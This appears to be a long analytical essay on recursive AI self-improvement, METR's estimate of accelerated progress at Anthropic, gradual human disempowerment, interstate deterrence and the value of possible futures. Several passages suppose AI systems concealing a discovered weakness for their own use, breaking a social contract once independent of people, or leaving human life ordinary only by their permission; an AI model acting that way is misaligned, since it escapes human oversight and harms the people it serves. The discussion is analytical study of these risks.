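In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how fast the generation time, the time an AI takes to build its successor, would have to shrink for runaway growth. If it stays at three months, AI improves by only four steps in a year, however large the steps are. If it starts at three months and halves with each generation, infinitely many generations fit into six months. The runaway growth that the standard equations produce when *r* exceeds 1 therefore requires the generation time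 to fall rapidly towards zero, which can't continue forever with real training runs. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

As far as Ord can tell, nobody in the field believes that AI will really become infinitely capable. Modellers expect something to stop the process, but they disagree about how far it would get first. Ord adds that models like these describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He regards them as roughly a lower bound, because a real AI company could pursue both.

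### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such a loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

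METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's conclusion relies on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
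| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that adds other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

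According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. They guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, their guess implies that it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

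Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the full case is stronger than the one METR could publish. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

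The public scores may also have a less dramatic explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and suggests that a large one-off jump came with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. METR and dprkay both reject the idea that there was only a jump, but their accounts differ on how much of the speed-up would last.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace of AI progress implies a far larger speed-up in researchers' labour. AI improves through better software and more computing power, so if software alone caused the doubling, it must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Discovering better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square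 of the speed-up in software. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but her own assumptions give a reason for doubt. On those assumptions, labour must speed up tenfold to double the pace of progress. A hundredfold speed-up in labour, with no more computing, would make software improve ten times as fast and AI as a whole five and a half to seven times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That would be an extraordinary year, but experiments would increasingly hold the researchers back.

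A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that *r* exceeds 1. A company that gives its programmers a much better tool will speed up once, whether or not the gain sustains itself. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising while computing and staff grew no faster than before. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

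### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. He wants AI developers to use it as a shared measure for pacing their work.

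Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is about seven times as fast, while standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI's recent rapid progress may have an ordinary explanation rather than a feedback loop. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ideas that people had already found, and used computing power that was already available. If so, the rapid progress will end, but ten months of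 data from one company can't show whether it will.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do, because developers then train models further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an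 excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Sceptics have long argued that self-improving loops are common and usually don't lead to explosive growth. Ramez Naam observed in 2014 that Intel already used its own computers, along with thousands of engineers, to design better chips, and no such growth followed. Naam (2026) took the sceptical side again in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* A weakness of the Intel example is that better chips didn't give Intel more engineers, whereas better AI software gives a company more automated researchers on the same hardware.

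Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, finds feedback loops in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A rough calculation from existing data suggests that these loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. A loop's strength depends on the product of the effects along it. If AI that is 1% better raised research output by 0.5%, and every 1% of extra research output made AI 1.6% better, one trip round the loop would improve AI by a further 0.8%, and the gains would shrink with each round. The paper also allows for the possibility that AI gets better at the benchmarks AI researchers use without improving much at other valuable work.

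AI agents may also be poor at teamwork, which Imas says most benchmarks don't yet track. If ten thousand agents can't divide up a research programme, they will get much less done than ten thousand researchers.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel replies to critics of his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He has long argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. But he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within months from falling short of top experts to solving famous problems. Pachocki makes a similar comparison, and thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

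The case that AI can speed up its own research is strong where a computer can score the result. Anthropic regularly asks each new model to make some training code run faster. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Speed is easy to measure, so a model can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help.

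Other parts of AI research call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, as part of its November tests of AI research skills, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for capability rests on METR's earlier set of tasks, so it would be too high if real research depends more on judgement than those tasks did. Output figures can mislead too. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the spring of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

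Checking an idea also takes much more computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check most proofs with little computation, but testing a new training method means training a model with it. Suppose each test takes 1% of a company's chips for a day. The company can then test about 36,500 ideas a year, however many its agents propose. If one idea in 10,000 works, it will find three or four good ones a year. Agents with better judgement, whose ideas worked one time in 1,000, would find 36 with the same chips. AI research should therefore speed up quickly where small tests are enough, and more slowly where only a full-sized training run can show whether an idea works, unless AI learns to predict well which ideas will succeed.

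### A jump in AI and a jump in the world

An explosion in AI capability would not automatically bring equally rapid change elsewhere. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. Someone can believe the first two and doubt the third. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, is increasingly sceptical that AI safety debates should centre on an explosion.

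The limits described in earlier sections would fare differently after a software explosion.

| Limit on change | After a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Scarce expert thinking | Gone |
| Unreliable agents that work badly in teams | Probably gone |
| Computer work that only people can do | Mostly gone, except where customers or laws want a person |
| Robots that lack skill | Much weaker, though someone still has to build the robots |
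| Trials, construction and power supply | Still there, but better designs would shorten some of them |
| Chance, missing data and chaos | Still there |
| Laws, licences and people's consent | Still there for as long as people keep them |

The economic effect could be large without producing explosive growth. In the weak-link model, free computer work would raise output by between 19% and nearly 80%. Spread over five years, that gain would add 3.5 to 12.5 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then fall back unless machines also took over physical work.

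A software jump could have its largest effect on robots, because today's humanoids mostly lack skill, which is a software problem. If AI solved it, the industrial explosion that Binder describes could begin, but building the robots would still take time. Going from 100,000 capable humanoids to 160 million, one for each American worker, would take between ten and eleven doublings, or more than five years even if the number doubled every six months.

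Narayanan's account of slow adoption allows for an exception if AI learns to improve itself. His argument would then rest on the limits in the last few rows of the table, which protect ordinary life only against changes that need construction or permission. Breaking into computers needs neither. After a software explosion, physical bottlenecks could keep GDP growth in single digits for years but do little to prevent a change in who holds power.

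## Could an ordinary-seeming world last?

The world could seem ordinary for a while alongside very capable AI, because economic growth could stay in single digits for years after AI began to improve itself. People who argue for an extreme future can accept this, and claim only that such a period would not last. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the fullest defence of that claim, predates the current AI boom. It considers four kinds of long-run future: extinction, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above the present level of technology, and a "posthuman" condition in which something as basic as lifespan or population size has changed radically.

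Bostrom thought a plateau unlikely. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100. He also expected technologies that could greatly extend healthy life and let people adjust their own moods and personalities. Anyone who expects a permanent plateau has to explain what would stop this progress, and Bostrom found no law of physics that would. Technical difficulty would only delay it, unless biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all ran into barriers that trial and error couldn't overcome. People might choose to stop, but every country and underground movement would have to comply for tens of thousands of years.

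Bostrom also argued that the longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow band of conditions he calls human. He gave no figure, but if the chance of leaving the band were 10% per century, the chance of staying for 50 centuries, roughly the length of recorded history, would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An ordinary-seeming world should be even less likely to last, since a society could remain human in Bostrom's sense and still baffle a visitor from the 2020s.

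On the same assumption, though, the world has an even chance of staying in the band for about 650 years. The bigger worry is that AI could speed up technological change. If it fit a century of change into each decade, and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of staying in the band for even one century would be 35%.

### When the risk changes

The 0.5% figure assumes that the risk is the same every century and that each century is independent of the last. The table shows how much the figure depends on these assumptions.

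| Chance of leaving the band | Still inside after 10 centuries | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every century | 35% | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 1% every century | 90% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 10% in the first century, then halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the last row, most of the danger comes early, and a world that gets through the first few centuries will probably stay in the band forever. Bostrom allows for this when he says that cycles of collapse must eventually end unless the chance of a break falls towards zero fast enough. He also suggests that a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence might become much safer, because it would have superintelligent foresight and planning. The same foresight could protect a plateau.

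Lock-in would by definition make the risk fall, and deliberate maintenance could also reduce it. Carpenters have kept parts of the Hōryū-ji temple in Japan standing for about 1,300 years, while few neglected wooden buildings last a century.

Uncertainty about the risk also matters. Suppose someone gives even odds to a risk of 10% per century and a risk of 0.1%. The chance of the world staying ordinary for 50 centuries is 0.5% in the first case and 95% in the second, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 48%. Calculating from the average risk, about 5% per century, would wrongly give 7.5%. If there is a fair chance that the world could settle into a stable arrangement, a long plateau is therefore much more likely than the average risk suggests.

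The sum is a strong argument that an ordinary world wouldn't last if nobody maintained it, but a weak one if someone is able and willing to do so. The case for the final premise therefore depends on whether anyone could keep maintaining such a world as AI improved.

### Handing over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of civilisation without any AI seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive around 60% of American GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and replace the soldiers, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

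Competition would drive the change. A company that let AI make its investment decisions might outperform one that waited for a committee, and a country that automated its army might overtake one that didn't. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on how people already use AI, adds an earlier step, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams' work no longer reflected their human members' values but still won customers, the drift could begin while people held all the jobs.

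How quickly companies that delegate their decisions to AI displaced the others would depend on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with 1% of an industry. If they grow 3% a year faster than the others, they need about 155 years to reach half of it. If they grow 20% a year faster, they need about 25. Human oversight could therefore survive for generations if it put companies at only a small disadvantage, but not if AI's main advantage was its speed.

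Kulveit and colleagues expect the obvious remedies to shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparison with oil-rich countries such as Venezuela, whose governments live on oil revenue and have less reason to serve their citizens. It recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. Norway is both rich in oil and well governed, but it had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still needs its workers.

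This account undermines the premise that the goals of whoever holds overwhelming power determine the outcome. Even if every AI faithfully did what its owner asked, the result could be something no owner wanted. But that doesn't make a middling future more likely, because competition with nobody in charge might push people aside as surely as a hostile AI would.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People notice what is happening to them, organise, vote, strike and sometimes riot. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Leaving out this resistance is a serious weakness in any forecast of a smooth decline. But Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI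 could set off a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. Resistance might preserve human control and still end ordinary life.

Power could also end up with a few people. Governments have always relied on soldiers and police, who could refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove that check. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI enforcement of the law could give unprecedented power to the companies or authoritarian governments that controlled it. Perfect enforcement could also obstruct reform, since campaigns against bad laws have often begun with people breaking them. The rulers' goals would then determine the outcome. A ruler who liked ordinary life might preserve it for a very long time, and no one else would have a way to object.

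### One broken link

Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may also make its harms arrive sooner. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In an extreme case, output depends entirely on the weakest of 20 tasks. Making the other 19 infinitely productive would then add nothing to output, and a failure in any of the 20 would halt it. If each task independently had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Real economies are less fragile because they have spare parts, backup systems and substitutes. Still, an ordinary-seeming world could face growing dangers for years before it received most of AI's benefits.

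Cryptography is one of these links, since banks, hospitals and governments rely on it to keep data secret and prove who sent a message. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

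Existing institutions handled the discovery well. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They brought forward the switch to post-quantum cryptography in their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) described the rivals' joint statement as rare. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took it as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse was imminent.

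The hurry makes sense because somebody else may find the same weaknesses. If the chance of that is 3% a month, an organisation that needs seven months to switch has a 19% chance of being too late, and one that needs three years has a 67% chance. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs." Hospitals and small agencies will probably take much longer to switch than Anthropic does. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

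The case is encouraging about similar shocks, because the people who found the problem wanted to fix it, and governments' years of preparation for quantum computers meant a replacement already existed. It is much weaker evidence about larger shocks. If someone designs a new virus, nobody has a tested replacement for the human immune system, and an AI that found a weakness for its own use wouldn't report it. The world is also still absorbing this shock, since most of the migration lies ahead.

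### Law, property and trade

A world with many AI systems might stay stable if none of them could dominate and all of them had to obey the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents within corporations, called A-corps, so that existing corporate law applies to them. Governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money, and people would keep the power to vote and regulate.

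The weak point is the companies' growing wealth. If their assets grew 15% a year and everyone else's grew 3%, the companies would go from owning 1% of all wealth to half in about 42 years. A yearly tax of roughly 10% on their assets would keep their share of wealth steady, but voters would have to keep imposing it on increasingly powerful companies that could lobby, hire the best advisers and move abroad.

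*Against Coercion* (2026) recommends a social contract that recognises AI agents as legal persons. It argues that AI would keep the contract because it needs human society to maintain power grids, supply chains and legal institutions. That may be true of today's systems, but it would stop being true once robots could run the power stations. AI would then lose this reason to keep the contract just as it became most able to break it.

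Trade might give AI a more lasting reason to deal with people. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. However, *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes a model in which far more powerful AI agents bring the other agents no economic benefit in any equilibrium. Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee anyone a living either. A farmer who makes $1,000 a year from a rented field would lose it if an AI company offered the landlord $50,000 for the site, however willing the company was to trade, whereas a farmer who owned the field would get the $50,000. Much therefore depends on who owns land, energy and shares when AI takes over most work, and on whether the law still protects their ownership afterwards.

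### Deterrence between states

Governments might also keep AI from becoming powerful enough to disrupt ordinary life. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the present situation to nuclear deterrence. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country complete dominance, or that might get out of control. Rivals would start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no government would dare to start such a project because all would know the consequences. This would protect ordinary life by delaying superintelligence, so it doesn't show that the two can coexist.

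Its proponents don't expect the standoff to last for decades either. They see it as a period in which states could develop ways to inspect one another's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the standoff would weaken because better chips and software would eventually let developers make progress without the giant data centres that are easy to find and attack. If the computing needed for a given training run fell by 60% a year, roughly the rate at which Tadepalli estimates AI's computing needs for a given task are falling, a project that fills a data centre with 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 in five years.

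Deterrence could also fail violently. If projects became too secure to sabotage quietly, governments could stop them only with missiles, and one might fire because it wrongly believed that a rival was close to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless, so the threat may not be credible. They also think that nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. Even a 1% chance of failure each year adds up to 63% over a century. Deterrence might work for a few decades, but something else would have to replace it.

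### AI as caretaker

Powerful AI could keep the world ordinary. Bostrom concedes that a plateau could last if a very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance and population control, chose to preserve the status quo. AI would make such a system more practical because it could monitor for forbidden research everywhere, continuously and by unchanging standards. People might otherwise live much as they do now, with jobs, families and elections, but they could not vote to allow the forbidden technologies.

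A caretaker AI is the only one of these arrangements that would grow stronger as AI improved. Its weakness is that it would need to understand what people valued about ordinary life and protect it for centuries. MIRI's researchers think that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the right goals. A caretaker with slightly wrong goals might preserve the shops and offices while suppressing every new idea. If people did know how to build a trustworthy caretaker, many would probably ask it for something better than life in the 2020s.

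Bostrom also suggests that a system able to monitor everyone and steer human development might change human life so much that it would no longer count as the human condition. This objection is strongest if the system had to manipulate what people wanted, and weaker if the system only stopped a few kinds of laboratory work and left everyone else alone.

### Paying for people

People may keep wanting things from other people, which could preserve jobs and daily routines even alongside superintelligence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists what might stay scarce even when machines can do most work, including human attention, care, legitimacy and goods that people want because few can have them. Parents might want a human teacher, and defendants might insist on a human judge.

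But people can't support an economy only by buying one another's services. Suppose they receive an income *K* from shares, land and government payments, and spend a fraction *h* of their total income on one another's services. Their total income is then *K*/(1 − *h*), which is twice *K* if they spend half of it this way and five times *K* if they spend four-fifths. If *K* falls to zero, so does their total income, and they can no longer buy food or electricity from the machines. AIs could replace the lost income by buying human services, though it is unclear why they would.

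Legitimacy is different because it can give people power as well as wages. As long as the public accepts only laws passed by elected people and sentences given by human judges, some people must remain in those positions. But they govern only if they do more than sign what AI gives them.

### Ordinary life by permission

In an ordinary-seeming world, the final say could therefore belong either to people or to AI systems that allow life to stay ordinary or have no reason to change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People might stay numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, while permanently losing influence over where civilisation is going. Delegating decisions doesn't amount to this, because people can delegate and still keep the ability to change the rules. The loss is permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their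 influence.

| | People govern | AI permits |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, shops and the commute | Familiar | Familiar |
| Elections | Winners can change any policy, including AI policy | Winners can change only what the AI systems don't oppose |
| Expert advice | Officials can check it and reject it | Officials need AI to explain it and AI to check it |
| Switching off AI | Expensive but possible | Impossible, or fatal to the economy |

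Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of the second column relative disempowerment. Incomes rise, crime falls and elections take place on schedule, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but these peoples have little influence over the countries around them. Moving from the first column to the second might take decades of small changes. Bostrom describes this danger with Jared Diamond's term "creeping normalcy", a slow trend that people accept because no single step is large enough to provoke them.

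The second kind of world might still last a long time, but its people could do little to make it last. It would end when the AI systems' goals changed, when competition between them made human needs too expensive to meet, or when one of them found a better use for the land. A world that people governed could also end badly, but its people would have a chance to notice the danger and correct it.

Growth and employment figures can't show whether people are still in control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. Those measures would help, but a high share might mean only that AI gives good advice and people are content to take it. A better test would be whether people can refuse the advice. If a government overruled its AI systems on something important, such as closing a profitable data centre,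 and the decision held, people would still have some control. Overruling AI occasionally, while the losses from doing so are still small, would also help officials keep the skill and habit of making their own decisions.

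## Is the value of the future really two-peaked?

The fourth premise of the argument for an extreme future is that the goals in charge lead to either an excellent future or a catastrophe. This is partly a claim about value, since two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is a success or an existential catastrophe. So the premise could be false even if everything the argument assumes about AI is true.

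Philosophers often measure the value of futures by comparing gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and extinction is exactly as good as getting the other for certain. If extinction scores 0 on this scale and the best attainable future scores 100, the two-peaked premise implies that scores like 40 are very unlikely.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone who wants to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. Under it, futures worth 80 and 100 are equally OK. Bostrom thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously.

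Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) turns this condition into a precise claim called Dichotomy. It holds that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take. The last clause makes the claim much stronger, because Dichotomy would be false if people could deliberately steer the world to a score of 40, even if that score would almost never come about by accident.

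Dichotomy supports Maxipok if people can move probability from the bad cluster to the good one, and if differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between them. In that case, the only way to do much good for the long-term future is to make catastrophe less likely.

### A world government that costs 5%

Forethought splits the effect of any action in two. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we take the action. Counting catastrophe as zero, the action's total impact is:

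(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future would be without a catastrophe.

Suppose new biological weapons create a 1% risk that a small terrorist group kills everyone on Earth. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The world government would therefore lower the expected value of the future by 4, yet someone following Maxipok would choose it. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

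The result depends on the loss being permanent. If later generations had a 90% chance of undoing the damage soon, the expected loss would be only 0.5 and the government would be worth having. Some people defend Maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything short of extinction fade over the very long run. Forethought replies that AI could enforce laws and institutions indefinitely, and considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. It adds that, if those effects did fade, the right rule would be to keep alive some civilisation descended from ours. An AI civilisation that had killed every human would satisfy that rule.

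### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that many civilisations that are good enough would, over time, approach the best possible path. Forethought compares this to gravity, since objects that come close enough to a planet fall into orbit or hit it, while others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach, say, 90%.

One reason to expect this is that people may satisfy their selfish wants sooner than their moral ones. Suppose someone's satisfaction is $1 million × ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. Once they have spent a million dollars on themselves, giving away another dollar satisfies them more than keeping it. With a million dollars they would give nothing, but with a billion they would give 99.9%. If future people are enormously rich, even a weak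 wish to do good could lead them to spend most of their resources on it.

Forethought objects that some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied. People might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand for resources has no limit either. Moral wants can also be mistaken, so a rich civilisation might fill space with temples to its god. A dictator who lived forever could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind.

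These are good objections to the idea that every surviving civilisation ends up near the best, but they don't show that civilisations end up in the middle. A universe full of pointless temples is worth close to nothing, so it falls in the bad cluster, as Dichotomy predicts for failures. A dictator who spent a third of his resources well and wasted the rest would be a better counterexample. The case against convergence therefore depends on there being people, or AIs, who care about the good to an intermediate degree.

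### A pleasant Earth, scored twice

The second argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. If the limit is fairly low, many different futures would come close to it, so the main question would be whether humanity survives at all. Forethought's example of a future that might be near the limit is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, wars have ended, nature has recovered, and science continues without endangering anyone. Most people would not give up a guarantee of this for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

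A toy calculation shows how much depends on whether value has a limit. Count the average life today as 1 unit of wellbeing and a wonderfully happy life as 10. Suppose that the best future has ten billion such happy people around each of the roughly 10²² star systems we could reach, and that all futures last equally long. If value is proportional to total wellbeing, a future's score is its share of that maximum. If value is bounded, let the score be 100 × tanh(*W*/50), where *W* is total wellbeing in billions of units. This score rises steeply at first and then levels off at 100.

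| Future | Wellbeing at any time | Score if value grows with resources | Score if value is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Life as now, 8 billion people | 8 billion | practically 0 | 16 |
| Pleasant Earth, 10 billion very happy people | 100 billion | practically 0 | 96 |
| Common-sense utopia, 100 billion very happy people | 1 trillion | practically 0 | 100 |
| Half the reachable stars settled | 5 × 10³² | 50 | 100 |
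| All the reachable stars settled | 10³³ | 100 | 100 |

The pleasant Earth sits near the top peak in one column and at the bottom in the other, so neither scoring makes it middling. Someone who wants to call an ordinary-seeming future middling therefore needs a view of value between these two, or a bound that happens to put such a future in the middle. Life as it is now scores 16 in the bounded column only because of the scale chosen for the example.

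Forethought rejects the bounded view as a defence of Dichotomy. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to approach it, but high enough that the present world isn't already close to it. A bounded view also makes the value of what we do today depend on how happy ancient societies or distant aliens are, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a huge amount of wellbeing, anything humanity adds is a small change, over which value rises almost in proportion to the wellbeing added. People with bounded values would then act much as if value had no limit.

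That last objection depends on the shape of the curve. With the tanh curve in the table, a large amount of alien happiness would reduce the value of everything humanity could add, but the pleasant Earth would still provide about 98% of the maximum value we could add. A curve that levels off more slowly, such as *W*/(*W* + 50), behaves as Forethought describes.

The more serious objection is that badness doesn't appear to have a limit, even if goodness does. Forethought asks us to imagine the whole solar system supporting a vast number of beings in excruciating pain. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then differ enormously from one another, and making one of them less bad could matter a great deal. If the best future is worth only about as much as common-sense utopia, the worst could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Human survival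 would then have negative expected value if the chance of the worst future were even slightly above 1 in 10²². This follows from the assumptions, but many people adopt bounded values because they distrust arguments from tiny probabilities, and they may distrust this one too.

Some utilitarians, who judge futures by their total happiness, go to the other extreme. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain runs on about 20, so the light of a star like it could power about 2 × 10²⁵ brains. That is about two million billion times the ten billion people per star in the table. If a utopia used all that energy to produce happiness, even the last row of the table would score practically zero next to it. On this view, the value of the future is sharply two-peaked, but extinction, ordinary life and a galaxy of contented families all fall in the lower peak, so the probability of utopia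 matters far more than the probability of survival.

Many people would find a universe made entirely of brains dreadful, because it would have no forests, no dogs and perhaps no friendship. Even utilitarians can object to the two-peaked view, because an AI with mixed goals might devote half the stars to maximum happiness and half to other aims, and leave a few planets for ordinary human life. That future would score about 50, compared with 100 for the pure utopia. If it were five times as likely, it would contribute two and a half times as much expected value. Defenders of the two-peaked view doubt that a superintelligence would keep such mixed goals, and think that resources devoted to anything except happiness would produce almost none of it.

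### How much better is the best?

The third argument for Dichotomy starts from the same idea. Forethought uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If valorium is at least a thousand times better than nearly everything else a civilisation would likely make, a future either produces valorium or is close to worthless.

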